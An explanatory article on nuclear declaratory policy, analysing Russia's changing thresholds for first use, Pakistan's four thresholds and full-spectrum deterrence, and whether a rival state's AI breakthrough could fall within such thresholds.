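# Nuclear doctrines that allow first use against non-nuclear threats, and whether a rival's AI breakthrough would qualify

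## What is a nuclear threshold?

A nuclear threshold is the condition that a state says must be met before it would consider using nuclear weapons. Some governments set it very high, requiring that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons against them. Others set it lower, so that an invasion or some other non-nuclear harm might be enough. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Only China and India pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*. Israel has never acknowledged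 its arsenal and so has declared no threshold.

### What governments say and what they plan

Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons. *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Chambers, Milne et al., 2021), a study for the Pentagon, sorts such policies into three types. Some states announce that they may use nuclear weapons first, some promise that they won't, and some are deliberately vague, which strategists call calculated ambiguity. War plans are secret documents that set out how the armed forces would use the weapons. "Doctrine" is a broader term. Kristensen and Korda use it for the goals and missions that guide the deployment and use of nuclear weapons, from which a state's forces and public statements both follow.

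A country's public pledges about nuclear weapons can differ greatly from its war plans. In 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised that his country would never use nuclear weapons first. Germany later obtained military records of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. A French diplomat, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *‘No First Use’ and Nuclear Weapons*, wrote in 1999 that these records showed plans for nuclear and chemical attacks in Germany from the start of a war, even if NATO was using only conventional weapons. The evidence is incomplete because the archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed, as Chambers and colleagues point out. Historians therefore rely on East German files and interviews with former officials, which may not reflect what Moscow intended. NATO's leaders had not trusted the pledge, and Boris Yeltsin's government dropped it in 1993.

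Outsiders can also look at posture, meaning where the warheads are and how quickly crews could launch them. For decades, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so it would have had to bring them together before striking first, and other states might have noticed. Kristensen and Korda now think that perhaps 34 of China's 620 warheads are with operational forces, though they consider the figure quite uncertain.

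Declaratory policy is not enforceable in court, and a leader could abandon it quickly. Several specialists doubt that adversaries pay it much attention. In *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use*, Narang and Panda (2021) grant that adversaries care more about what the United States can do with its weapons than about what it says, but they think US allies do pay attention, because their existence may depend on an American promise. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024) found that adversaries believed the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges only when relations were already fairly benign, or when the state making the pledge had no ability to use nuclear weapons first against them. Chambers and colleagues go further and conclude that declaratory policy does not affect the risk of miscalculation in a crisis, although many other things do.

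Most of this scepticism is about promises of restraint, though. A general loses little by doubting a no-first-use pledge and staying on guard, but he may march his army into a nuclear attack if he wrongly dismisses a threat. Adversaries therefore have a reason to study a stated threshold even when they suspect a bluff.

Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, uses thresholds in his method for judging menacing statements in a crisis. He asks whether the leader who can order a launch stands behind the statement, and whether it contains a clear demand. He then asks whether the state's losses meet the criteria for nuclear use set by its doctrine or leaders, and whether the state would have to act at once to relieve the danger. Answering the question about losses requires some declared threshold to measure them against. The answer is still a judgement,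 since leaders may not know in advance what they would do.

A state also has to communicate its threshold to the rival it wants to deter. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1986–87, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told a visiting Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if anyone threatened its existence. According to Perkovich, the journalist then spent several weeks looking for a higher bid for the interview, so the warning was published long after the Pakistani leader had intended.

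### Going first, and promising not to

First use means using nuclear weapons, on any scale, before the adversary has used any. During the Cold War, NATO relied on the threat of American battlefield nuclear weapons to deter a conventional Soviet offensive through the Fulda Gap, a lowland corridor in Germany. Firing even one small warhead to stop such an offensive would have been first use.

A first strike is a far more ambitious nuclear attack, which aims to destroy the adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary can use them. A nuclear attack on a tank column, by contrast, would leave the enemy's missiles intact. The defence against a first strike is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines usually provide this capability because they are hard to find. Britain always has one at sea, carrying about 40 warheads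 by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, so it could still retaliate if an attacker destroyed every base in the country.

Governments make two kinds of promise about using nuclear weapons. One is a no-first-use pledge, a promise never to be the first to use them against anybody. China made the earliest public pledge in 1964. In its 2019 defence white paper, excerpted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), China promises "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances". India's pledge has an exception for major chemical and biological attacks. Other states cannot verify or enforce either country's pledge.

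A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against certain non-nuclear states. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers, have all given one. These promises are non-binding too, and several have exceptions, typically for a non-nuclear state that joins a nuclear-armed ally in an attack. An American assurance to non-nuclear treaty members can cover Brazil but not Russia, which has nuclear weapons. China's no-first-use pledge, if it is credible, covers both nuclear and non-nuclear states.

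Most nuclear states refuse to promise no first use. *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, offers an explanation based on the conventional military balance: a state that faces a stronger conventional army depends more on nuclear threats. This fits Russia well. Observers attribute its 1993 decision to drop its no-first-use pledge to the new weakness of its conventional forces relative to an enlarging NATO. The explanation also fits Pakistan, which faces a much larger Indian army. It fits the United States badly, since the country has very strong conventional forces but still keeps the option of first use, partly because its allies in Europe and East Asia rely on American nuclear weapons to deter major non-nuclear attacks.

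### Six questions to ask of any threshold

A threshold clause may run to only a dozen words and still contain several separate conditions. Six questions help to take it apart:

1. What does the state mean to protect?
2. What kind of act triggers the threshold?
3. By what means must the adversary act?
4. How grave must the harm be?
5. Must the act have happened, or is it enough that it is imminent?
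6. Who judges?

Take an invented clause: "State X may use nuclear weapons if an armed attack endangers its survival."

This wording covers only X's own survival. It does not cover X's allies, or its ships and troops abroad, unless losing them would put the state itself at risk. "Survival" is also ambiguous. If a foreign army removed X's government but left the country, its borders and its people in place, the fallen rulers would surely say that the state had not survived, though their successors might disagree.

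The trigger is an armed attack. Tanks crossing the border qualify. On an ordinary reading, sanctions don't, however damaging they are, and neither does a rival's purchase of better weapons. A naval blockade or a cyberattack on the power grid is arguable. The clause sets no limit on the means of attack. X has not confined itself to responding to nuclear attacks, or to nuclear, chemical and biological ones, so a purely conventional invasion can meet the threshold, which leaves room for first use.

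The clause sets a lower bar for gravity by using "endangers" rather than "destroys", but it doesn't specify how much danger is enough. The certain loss of a border district probably falls short, while a one-in-ten chance of losing the capital might qualify. Replacing only the word "survival" with "sovereignty" or "vital interests" would lower the threshold and cover many more situations.

Timing is harder to judge, because the present tense of "endangers" suggests an attack in progress, but X might also apply it to an army massed on the border with orders to move at dawn. Strategists distinguish between pre-emption and prevention, and RAND's *Striking First* (2006) gives a standard example of each. Pre-emption is striking first because an enemy attack is believed to be imminent, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967 at the start of the Six-Day War. Prevention is striking when no attack is imminent,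 to avoid fighting a more dangerous rival later, often because the rival is about to gain a powerful new capability. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility was preventive.

International law treats pre-emption and prevention very differently, but officials often blur them. The American National Security Strategy of 2002, for example, used "preemption" for both. X's clause can be read to cover pre-emption but hardly prevention, because a forecast about a rival's future strength is not an armed attack.

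The clause doesn't specify who judges whether its conditions are met, so the decision falls to X's leader, who may have to make it quickly and with poor information. No ally or court has a say. The word "may" means the leader can still choose not to use nuclear weapons even if every condition is met. The adversary has to guess beforehand how X's leader will judge the situation.

The questions are most useful in borderline cases. An armoured assault on the capital meets every part of X's threshold. The seizure of an uninhabited island is an armed attack, but it is not grave enough. If a cyberattack blacks out the whole country for a month, the argument is mostly over whether it counts as "armed". If a rival is two years from finishing a weapon that could disarm X, the clause's plain wording does not apply, however frightened X's leader may be, because no attack has happened or is imminent.

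### Why AI has raised the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. A decisive AI capability is one that would let its owner dominate or disarm its rivals. The two need not arrive together. For example, a system that could only locate hidden submarines might be decisive without being general.

The question has come up because some analysts expect a lead in AI to shift power between states suddenly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" that overturned the nuclear balance. Rivals who saw this coming, the paper argues, might be tempted to prevent it through sabotage or attacks on data centres. But some of the likely rivals have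 nuclear weapons, and have published conditions under which they might use them first.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues against expecting a sudden shift, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and gain an advantage more often by working a new capability into their training, doctrine and routines than by inventing it. The argument looks weaker for something like a cyberweapon, which a small team could use without retraining an army. Where the argument holds, a rival's AI may not become decisive on any particular day, and a leader would struggle to show that a threshold based on an imminent attack had been reached.

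## How did Russia's threshold change?

Since 1993, Russia has used a series of documents, chiefly four military doctrines and two policies on nuclear deterrence, to state when it might respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The declared threshold rose in 2010 and fell in 2024.

### From 1993 to 2020

The first document was the military doctrine that Boris Yeltsin approved in November 1993, when his government dropped Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge. The government released only a summary, in which Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT unless they attacked Russia or its allies together with a nuclear power. The summary didn't specify how serious the attack had to be. Russia repeated the exception in its 1995 negative security assurance, for attacks "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state" (quoted in Liang and Mutalov,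 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*).

Vladimir Putin's first military doctrine, of April 2000, allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to "large-scale aggression" with conventional weapons, but only in "situations critical to the national security" of the country. This test was loose, because a situation can be critical to national security long before anyone is close to conquering the country. A losing war over one border region might have qualified.

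In February 2010 Dmitry Medvedev, then president, approved a doctrine with a much narrower test. It allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy (translation quoted in Schneider, 2025, *The Implications of Russia's New Nuclear Doctrine*). The losing border war would no longer have been enough, unless Russia's leaders expected it to bring down the state. The drafters dropped the words "large-scale", but a small attack could hardly threaten the existence of a country as large as Russia. The 2014 military doctrine kept the 2010 test, and so did the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence, a separate document that Putin signed in June 2020.

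Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, doubts that the higher threshold was ever sincere. He calls the 2010 wording a deception, perhaps a response to Barack Obama's calls for nuclear disarmament. He cites a 2009 remark by Andrey Shvaychenko, then commander of Russia's land-based strategic missiles, that they could end a conventional war on good terms for Russia through "single or multiple preventive strikes". He also cites Yuriy Baluyevskiy, a former chief of the General Staff, who said in 2014 that classified documents contain the conditions for pre-emptive nuclear strikes. These remarks are good evidence that Russia's plans were looser than its declarations, but the declared threshold still rose.

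| Document | What a conventional attack had to do |
|---|---|
| Military doctrine, 1993 | No level of harm stated |
| Military doctrine, 2000 | Be "large-scale", in "situations critical to the national security" |
| Military doctrines, 2010 and 2014 | Put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy |
| Basic Principles, 2020 | Same as 2010 |
| Fundamentals, November 2024 | Create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty "and (or)" territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

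### The five conditions of 2024

Putin previewed the current text before his Security Council on 25 September 2024 and signed it on 19 November, less than two days after news that Washington would let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), an analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), treats the date as part of an effort to frighten Western governments. The contents are older, however, and Putin said in September that specialists from several ministries had worked on them for a year.

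The official English version is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). "Fundamentals" is also translated as "Basic Principles." In paragraph 18, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after an attack with weapons of mass destruction or after a sufficiently grave conventional attack. Paragraph 19 lists five conditions that "enable the possibility" of use, but none of them obliges Russia to act, and paragraph 20 leaves the decision to the president.

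Condition (a), which was already in the 2020 document, is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. Russia doesn't have to know that the warheads are nuclear or wait for them to land, and the wording sets no minimum number of missiles. However, PISM argues that Russian thinking on this point has for years concerned a major attack on the country's nuclear arsenal and leadership, not a few short-range missiles.

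Condition (b) is an attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The 2020 version covered attacks on the territory of Russia and its allies. The 2024 version adds Russian forces and facilities abroad, so a chemical attack on a Russian base in another country could now qualify. The condition sets no minimum severity for the attack.

Condition (c) also predates 2024 and is the most unusual of the five. It covers actions against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The condition depends on the effect on Russia's second-strike capability, so it requires no threat to the state's survival or sovereignty and no particular type of weapon. The translations differ. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an informal translation from the US Naval War College, uses "a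 strike". The Foreign Ministry's translation has "actions by an adversary affecting" the infrastructure, which is closer to the Russian *vozdeystvie*, meaning an effect or influence of any kind. Under the Russian wording, a cyberattack that shut down a launch-command network could meet the condition, but a reader of the American translation might think that only bombs and missiles count.

Russia changed condition (d), the threshold for conventional attacks, in two ways. The condition now requires a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, rather than a threat to the state's existence. It also now covers Belarus, which is joined to Russia in a loose association called the Union State, but not Russia's other allies. For example, an attack on Kazakhstan with ballistic missiles or chemical weapons might fall under (a) or (b), but a conventional ground invasion would not fall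 under (d).

Condition (e), which is new, covers reliable data on a "massive launch" of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones, hypersonic weapons or other aerial vehicles, once they cross the Russian border. It can be met before any weapon explodes. The wording doesn't define "massive" and, unlike (d), sets no threshold of harm.

Specialists disagree about how far (e) reaches. Six Russian experts who discussed the new text for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, disagree among themselves. One of them, Oleg Krivolapov, writes that Russia's leaders will decide according to circumstances what counts as massive and which targets matter. Another, Dmitri Trenin, considers a massed attack sufficient grounds for a nuclear strike, whatever the missiles and drones can do. PISM reads (e) more narrowly and ties it, like (a), to an attack on the nuclear arsenal and the leadership.

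The text does not explain how paragraphs 18 and 19 fit together, so this remains open. If paragraph 18 applies to every item in paragraph 19, a conventional air raid must also create a critical threat to sovereignty or territory, and three hundred cheap drones aimed at oil depots would probably fall short. If each item is sufficient on its own, those drones could qualify as soon as they crossed the border. The first interpretation is more natural, since Russia reserves its right to use nuclear weapons in paragraph 18. But it makes item (e) partly redundant, and Trenin evidently does not share it.

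The clause on joint attack, which attracted much of the attention in 2024, is in paragraph 11, not among the five conditions. If a non-nuclear state commits aggression against Russia or its allies with the "participation or support" of a nuclear state, Russia will treat this as an attack by both. The paragraph defines who counts as an attacker but does not change the level of harm required for nuclear use. The non-nuclear state loses the protection of the 1995 assurance, and its nuclear backer becomes a possible target.

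Liang and Mutalov point out that paragraph 11 closely resembles the exception in the 1995 assurance, and Schneider credits the same observation to Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. But the older exception required "association or alliance" with a nuclear state, while paragraph 11 refers to "support," which could mean sending weapons or sharing intelligence. Schneider also objects that Russia now applies the idea to a country it invaded. Paragraph 10 goes further, because it treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by all of them. Krivolapov takes this as a warning that no NATO country could send troops against Russia and call it a private initiative.

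### "Critical", "sovereignty" and "aggression"

Russia has one conventional threshold, though a reader comparing the two English versions could think it has two. The American translation uses "critical threat" in paragraph 18 and "grave threat" in 19(d), but the Russian adjective is *kriticheskaya* in both places. The American translation also has Russia reserving the right to "deploy" nuclear weapons, which it already does. The Russian verb, *primenit'*, means to use them.

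The 2024 document does not define "critical". In ordinary language, a critical threat is one that could soon become decisive. A border skirmish should therefore not be enough, but Russia should not have to be near collapse either, which leaves a wide range of cases in between. The 2000 doctrine also used the word, to describe situations affecting national security. The 2024 test is tighter in what it protects, since sovereignty and territory are narrower than national security, but looser in that the aggression no longer has to be large-scale.

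"Sovereignty" can mean a government's control over its territory or, more broadly, its freedom to run the country without outside interference. Schneider considers the word potentially very permissive, and notes that in 2014 Putin described cyber espionage as a direct violation of sovereignty. This example proves less than he suggests, because 19(d) requires a critical threat that comes from aggression with conventional weapons, and stealing files meets neither requirement.

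Territorial integrity may be the more dangerous addition. The phrase "and (or)" makes it sufficient by itself, so Russia could invoke the clause over the loss of a province even if the government in Moscow was secure. It is also unclear which territory counts, since Russia claims parts of Ukraine as its own. When Putin previewed the change in September, he spoke of a moment "when the enemy, using conventional weapons, creates a critical threat to our sovereignty". The decree two months later added territorial integrity.

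The word "aggression" is also undefined, but the phrase around it limits the clause most, because it requires someone to be using conventional weapons (*obychnoe oruzhie*, literally "ordinary weapons") against Russia or Belarus. Sanctions do not count, nor does buying a better missile. In the Foreign Ministry's English version, "which creates a critical threat" could refer to the aggression or to the use of the weapons. The Russian is clearer because the participle agrees grammatically with "aggression". An adversary who combined a few missile strikes with a crippling cyberattack might therefore meet the condition through the combined effect, even if the missiles did little damage.

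The participle "creating" is also in the present tense, so the aggression must already be creating the threat. Paragraph 15 has a longer list of military risks, such as new weapons and attempts to isolate part of Russia, but Russia presents these as dangers to deter rather than conditions for nuclear use.

### Did Russia really lower the bar?

On paper, Russia lowered its threshold. The old test was a conventional attack that endangers the existence of the Russian state. The new test is a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, which includes every attack that met the old test and many that would leave the state in existence. PISM and Schneider both conclude that the declared threshold fell, and Kimball (2024), in *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, is only slightly more cautious.

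PISM didn't think the change made nuclear use in Ukraine more likely, because a nuclear attack would have been very risky for Russia, which already had the upper hand on the battlefield. It saw the document mainly as intimidation, but also as a sign that the war had weakened Russia's conventional forces. Schneider is far more alarmed. He thinks that Russia already had the lowest threshold in the world, that condition (e) is meant to let it bomb other countries' infrastructure without suffering the same in return, and that Putin will probably use nuclear weapons eventually unless someone deters him. He offers little evidence for that prediction beyond Putin's record of threats and aggression.

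Several of the Russian experts present the text as a clarification that could reduce risk. Krivolapov suggests "critical threat" probably just explains what the older phrase about the state's existence meant. He also thinks a more detailed list of conditions for nuclear use should reassure adversaries that Moscow won't use nuclear weapons in other circumstances, so they don't act rashly in the mistaken belief that a Russian strike is coming. Pyotr Topychkanov welcomes the relative openness with which Russia prepared and published the changes, and stresses that the text still calls nuclear use an extreme measure.

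But the same group also gives reasons to doubt that this was only a clarification. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, writes that the threshold has been "noticeably lowered", though he adds that the red lines are now clearer. Prokhor Tebin also accepts that it is lower, and calls the change restrained and responsible. Trenin says openly that the purpose was to frighten the enemy more effectively. Even if Krivolapov is right about "critical threat", the protection of Belarus and the condition on massed air attack can't be clarifications, because the old wording contained nothing like them.

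Russia's threshold can be lower than before and still be high, and some people treat the doctrine as a limit on Moscow itself. The strongest evidence for this comes from Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov. On 1 October 2026 he said that Russia did not intend to use nuclear weapons against European countries because that would contradict its doctrine, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Песков* (2026). If officials regularly argue this way, breaking the doctrine becomes a little more embarrassing, but not much harder. Krivolapov's reassurance depends on the list being exhaustive, and Russia has nowhere promised that it is. Paragraph 8 also allows Russia to adjust the document to suit new circumstances, as it did in 2024.

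### What the leaked files add

The state news agency TASS reported in September 2024 that Russia's nuclear doctrine has a confidential part describing the situations for nuclear use in detail. The best public evidence on what such documents may contain is a set of classified Russian military files, dated 2008 to 2014, that the *Financial Times* reported on in February 2024. Schneider summarises and quotes the newspaper's account.

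The files concern exercises for wars in particular regions and the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than distant cities. Experts who reviewed them for the newspaper concluded that the threshold was lower than any Russia had publicly admitted. One document permitted first use after "an enemy landing on Russian territory", or after the defeat of the units responsible for securing a border area. One purpose of nuclear strikes was "fear inducement". The possible targets included China, North Korea and Iran, all of which are friendly to Russia.

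For most of the period that the leaked files cover, Russia's public position was that it would answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only if the attack threatened the very existence of the state. An enemy landing on a remote stretch of coast would not have met that condition. So while the declared threshold was at its highest, officers were rehearsing nuclear use at a much lower one. The 2024 revision may therefore have brought the declared threshold closer to existing plans, though Schneider thinks the leaked criteria are lower than even the 2024 wording.

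The files may not reflect Russia's current plans, because the newest is twelve years old and Russia has since fought a long war. Exercise papers are also an imperfect guide to war plans. They show what the armed forces prepared for, but the president would decide whether to strike. An exercise meant to practise a nuclear strike needs a scenario in which somebody orders one, so its planners may choose conditions that a real president would reject.

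### Medvedev and Naryshkin on the doctrine

On 23 November 2026 Medvedev, now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article on sovereignty and nuclear weapons in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*. He argued that the doctrine in effect allows Russia to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does. *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара* (Rutkovskaya, 2026), published on the site of the state broadcaster Vesti, reports that Medvedev had in mind a massed non-nuclear air and space attack that could cause technological, environmental or social disasters. He wrote that such an attack raises the question of pre-emptive use. He then restated the rule that a preventive nuclear strike is permissible when the state's very existence is in danger, or when somebody has inflicted "unacceptable damage" on Russia.

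Medvedev's account is a poor guide to the 2024 text. The massed attack comes from condition (e), but the disasters come from the list of risks in paragraph 15. "Very existence" is the test that Medvedev himself approved in 2010 and that Putin dropped in 2024. The document uses "unacceptable damage" to describe what Russia must be able to inflict on an adversary, not as a reason for Russia to go first. Medvedev also switches between the Russian words for "pre-emptive" and "preventive" as if they meant the same thing. Neither word fits his example well, because a nuclear reply to a massed attack that had already done unacceptable damage would be first use, but it would come after the attack.

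His claim about Ukraine does involve acting early. *Rusya*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, says he argued that Western governments could force Moscow into a pre-emptive nuclear strike if they gave Kyiv nuclear weapons, secretly or openly. The doctrine lists placing nuclear weapons in a non-nuclear state among the risks to deter, but not among the five conditions. A strike on newly arrived weapons, with no launch in preparation, would be preventive, and paragraphs 18 and 19 do not provide for that.

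Medvedev added that Ukraine and NATO countries had already created situations in which Russia could have struck, but that Moscow first weighs the damage it has suffered and whether its response would be proportionate. That fits the wording of paragraph 19, where the conditions only make nuclear use possible. But he went on to write that if his scenarios occurred, Russia would have a duty, not just a right, to use nuclear weapons. The doctrine contains no such duty, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his own account of how Moscow decides.

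The article also makes a legal argument, excerpted in the newspaper Kommersant's *«Это должны в полной мере осознать все, кто сегодня играет с огнем»* (2026). In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Medvedev infers that international law does not forbid it in such a case. But the court left the question open rather than permitting nuclear use, and in the same opinion it found that nuclear use would generally violate the law of armed conflict. The argument also covers less than Russia's doctrine, because it depends on the state's survival being at stake, and an attack could critically threaten Russia's territorial integrity without endangering its survival.

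Sergei Naryshkin, the director of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said in a television documentary that Western governments know how responsibly Russia treats its nuclear status, but "if the threat to our country becomes fatal, we will stop at nothing". Kommersant's *Нарышкин допустил применение Россией ядерного оружия при «фатальной угрозе»* (2026) reported the remark on the night of 29 November. A "fatal" threat sounds more like the old test, a threat to the state's existence, than the current one, a critical threat to sovereignty or territory. But Naryshkin was giving a warning on television and did not refer to the doctrine's conditions, so his remark does not show that the threshold has gone back up.

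Neither man can order a launch. Medvedev's position carries some weight because the Security Council sets the main directions of nuclear deterrence policy under paragraph 24. But he is only its deputy chairman, and he was writing under his own name in a law journal, so his article does not amend a presidential decree. The document does not name Naryshkin's agency, which is covered only by paragraph 26, a general clause on other federal bodies that help carry out the president's decisions. Perkovich's first test is whether the leader who can order a launch backs the statement. By that test, both men's remarks are weak evidence of what Russia would do, though they are better evidence of what senior officials are willing to have foreigners believe.

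Peskov has less power than Medvedev or Naryshkin, but he speaks for the president. On 5 December 2026, journalists asked him about a *Financial Times* report in which a former Kremlin official described an alleged Russian intention to use nuclear weapons over a possible war with Europe. He told them to listen to serving officials, not former ones, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков прокомментировал сообщения о якобы намерении России применить ЯО* (2026). Medvedev and Naryshkin are both still in office, so this advice is little help in judging their statements.

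Putin himself has recently said that Russia would have to use its whole arsenal of available forces if Western countries attacked it together and directly. But on 19 November 2026, four days before Medvedev's article appeared, he joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in a statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must ever start one.

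## When might Pakistan use nuclear weapons first?

Pakistan has never published a nuclear doctrine, so outsiders must infer its thresholds from what officials say. *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Doctrine* (Noor, 2023) lists the main sources: statements by prime ministers and foreign ministers, press releases from the military's media wing, and the speeches of Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai. Kidwai was the first head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military secretariat that oversees the arsenal. After he retired, he advised the National Command Authority, the top decision-making body on nuclear weapons.

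Pakistan deliberately does not disclose its exact nuclear thresholds. Officials believe that an enemy who knew them would look for gaps between them, as Tasleem (2016) explains in *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine*. But they openly reject no first use. Kidwai told a seminar in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy," and repeated the sentence for emphasis, according to the newspaper Dawn. Tasleem found only one prominent dissenter, Asif Ali Zardari, who spoke in favour of no first use in November 2008, when he was president. The policy did not change, so a statement by Pakistan's head of state is not always a good guide to its thresholds.

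### The four thresholds

In December 2001 two Italian physicists spent five days in Pakistan studying nuclear security, as Dawn's *Italians here for N-safety talks* (2001) reported at the time. Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, was one of the people they met. Their account of the visit, Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*, is the first record of his thresholds. He told them that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only "if the very existence of Pakistan as a state is at stake". He then described four cases, all of them about India:

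1. India attacks Pakistan and conquers a large part of its territory.
2. India destroys a large part of Pakistan's army or air force.
3. India strangles Pakistan economically.
4. India destabilises Pakistan politically, or causes large-scale subversion inside the country.

This list is broader than Russia's conventional threshold, which requires the use of weapons, because it includes economic strangulation and subversion. India could do either without using weapons. The physicists gave a naval blockade and stopping the water of the Indus river as examples of economic strangulation.

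Kidwai gave no figures for "a large part". He also left unclear how the four cases relate to the general condition about Pakistan's existence. Pakistan survived the loss of its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the 1971 war with India, so a large loss of territory does not necessarily threaten its existence. Kidwai probably meant the cases as examples of what he would treat as an existential danger. All four cases describe harm that India has done or is doing, and none covers a weapon that India has built but not used.

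The physicists asked Kidwai whether his conditions were too broad and vague. He replied that there was no risk of nuclear war as long as both sides made rational decisions, because India would stay well away from the thresholds. The physicists found this answer "far from reassuring" and compared the policy to a local doomsday machine.

The list is less official than its fame suggests. The physicists warned that their quotations give the meaning of what people told them, but not always the exact words. Kidwai also had no authority to order a launch. He was secretary of the committee that supervises nuclear use, and he told the physicists that practically all nuclear decisions belonged to the head of government.

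But Kidwai has since endorsed the list in public. In a speech on 28 May 2025, he warned India that economic strangulation was "point number three" of Pakistan's "oft quoted four nuclear thresholds". The Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad (ISSI), a think tank funded by the Foreign Ministry, published the text in *The Future of Deterrence and Emerging Challenges* (2025). A critique in The Friday Times, a Pakistani newspaper, called his words in an earlier speech a "non-official official statement", which also describes the thresholds well. The thresholds are good evidence of how the nuclear establishment thinks, but they don't bind a prime minister.

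### From minimum to full-spectrum deterrence

After its 1998 nuclear tests, Pakistan said it wanted only "minimum credible deterrence", meaning no more weapons than it needed to deter India. Officials never treated the minimum as a fixed number. One said in 1999, in a remark that Noor quotes, that an Indian build-up would require Pakistan to reassess it.

India then looked for a way to fight without reaching Pakistan's thresholds. Its main attacking force, three large strike corps, was slow to mobilise. Under a plan called Cold Start, India would instead form eight smaller battle groups that could attack quickly along several routes. According to South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, these groups would seize and hold territory up to 50–80 km inside Pakistan, a limit chosen to avoid nuclear retaliation.

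Pakistan responded with Nasr, a ballistic missile with a range of only 60 km, which it first tested in April 2011. In its announcement, the military said the missile would add deterrence "at shorter ranges". Pakistan now describes its policy as full-spectrum deterrence, which means having nuclear options against every level of Indian attack, including limited conventional ones. Noor dates the policy to the 2011 announcement, while *Nuclear Emulation* (Dalton and Tasleem, 2019) dates it to 2013.

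Kidwai gave the fullest description of the spectrum in May 2023, in *25 years of Yom Takbeer* (Kidwai 2023). It covers ranges "from 0 meters to 2750 kms" and explosive yields at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. Possible targets include cities, military sites and battlefield forces. The 2,750 km figure is the range of the Shaheen III missile, which can reach Indian islands in the Bay of Bengal. The zero alarmed analysts because a nuclear weapon with no range sounds like a land mine. A government-sponsored think tank later quoted Kidwai as saying that the zero was "metaphorical" and that missile ranges had not changed. Noor therefore takes 60 km as the real minimum, though she suspects that somebody in the establishment had been considering shorter-range weapons.

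Officials deny that any of this was a change of doctrine. Kazmi (2026), a retired brigadier who advises the Strategic Plans Division on arms control, insists in *Chaghai, Marka-e-Haq and Deterrence by Design* that full-spectrum deterrence was always part of minimum deterrence. But in 2001 Kidwai told the Italian physicists that nuclear artillery was not part of the programme at that time. Kazmi also says Pakistan never called Nasr a tactical nuclear weapon, because there is nothing tactical about nuclear weapons. Kidwai, however, listed "tactical" weapons as a category in 2023, and in 2024 he described Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons as "weapons of peace", according to Dawn (2024). Pakistan now has a weapon for use against an advancing column, and Tasleem concludes that this effectively lowered the threshold for nuclear use.

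### How a limited advance could become nuclear

Under Cold Start, if militants attacked an Indian city and India blamed Pakistan, Indian battle groups would cross the border. According to Kidwai, they would establish footholds within 48 to 96 hours. They would stop after taking a strip of land, so that India could argue it had not conquered "a large part" of Pakistan.

Pakistan would fight back with conventional forces. If they stopped the Indian advance, neither the territorial nor the military threshold would be at risk. But Tasleem argues that if the Indian army broke through and Pakistan could not reverse the defeat, its leaders would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons, since holding back would discredit full-spectrum deterrence. She also cites Feroz Hasan Khan, a Pakistani scholar with long experience of simulation games, who expects that even a "limited" Indian war would cross two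 or three of the four thresholds. India might intend to stop before reaching them, but it can't be sure where they are.

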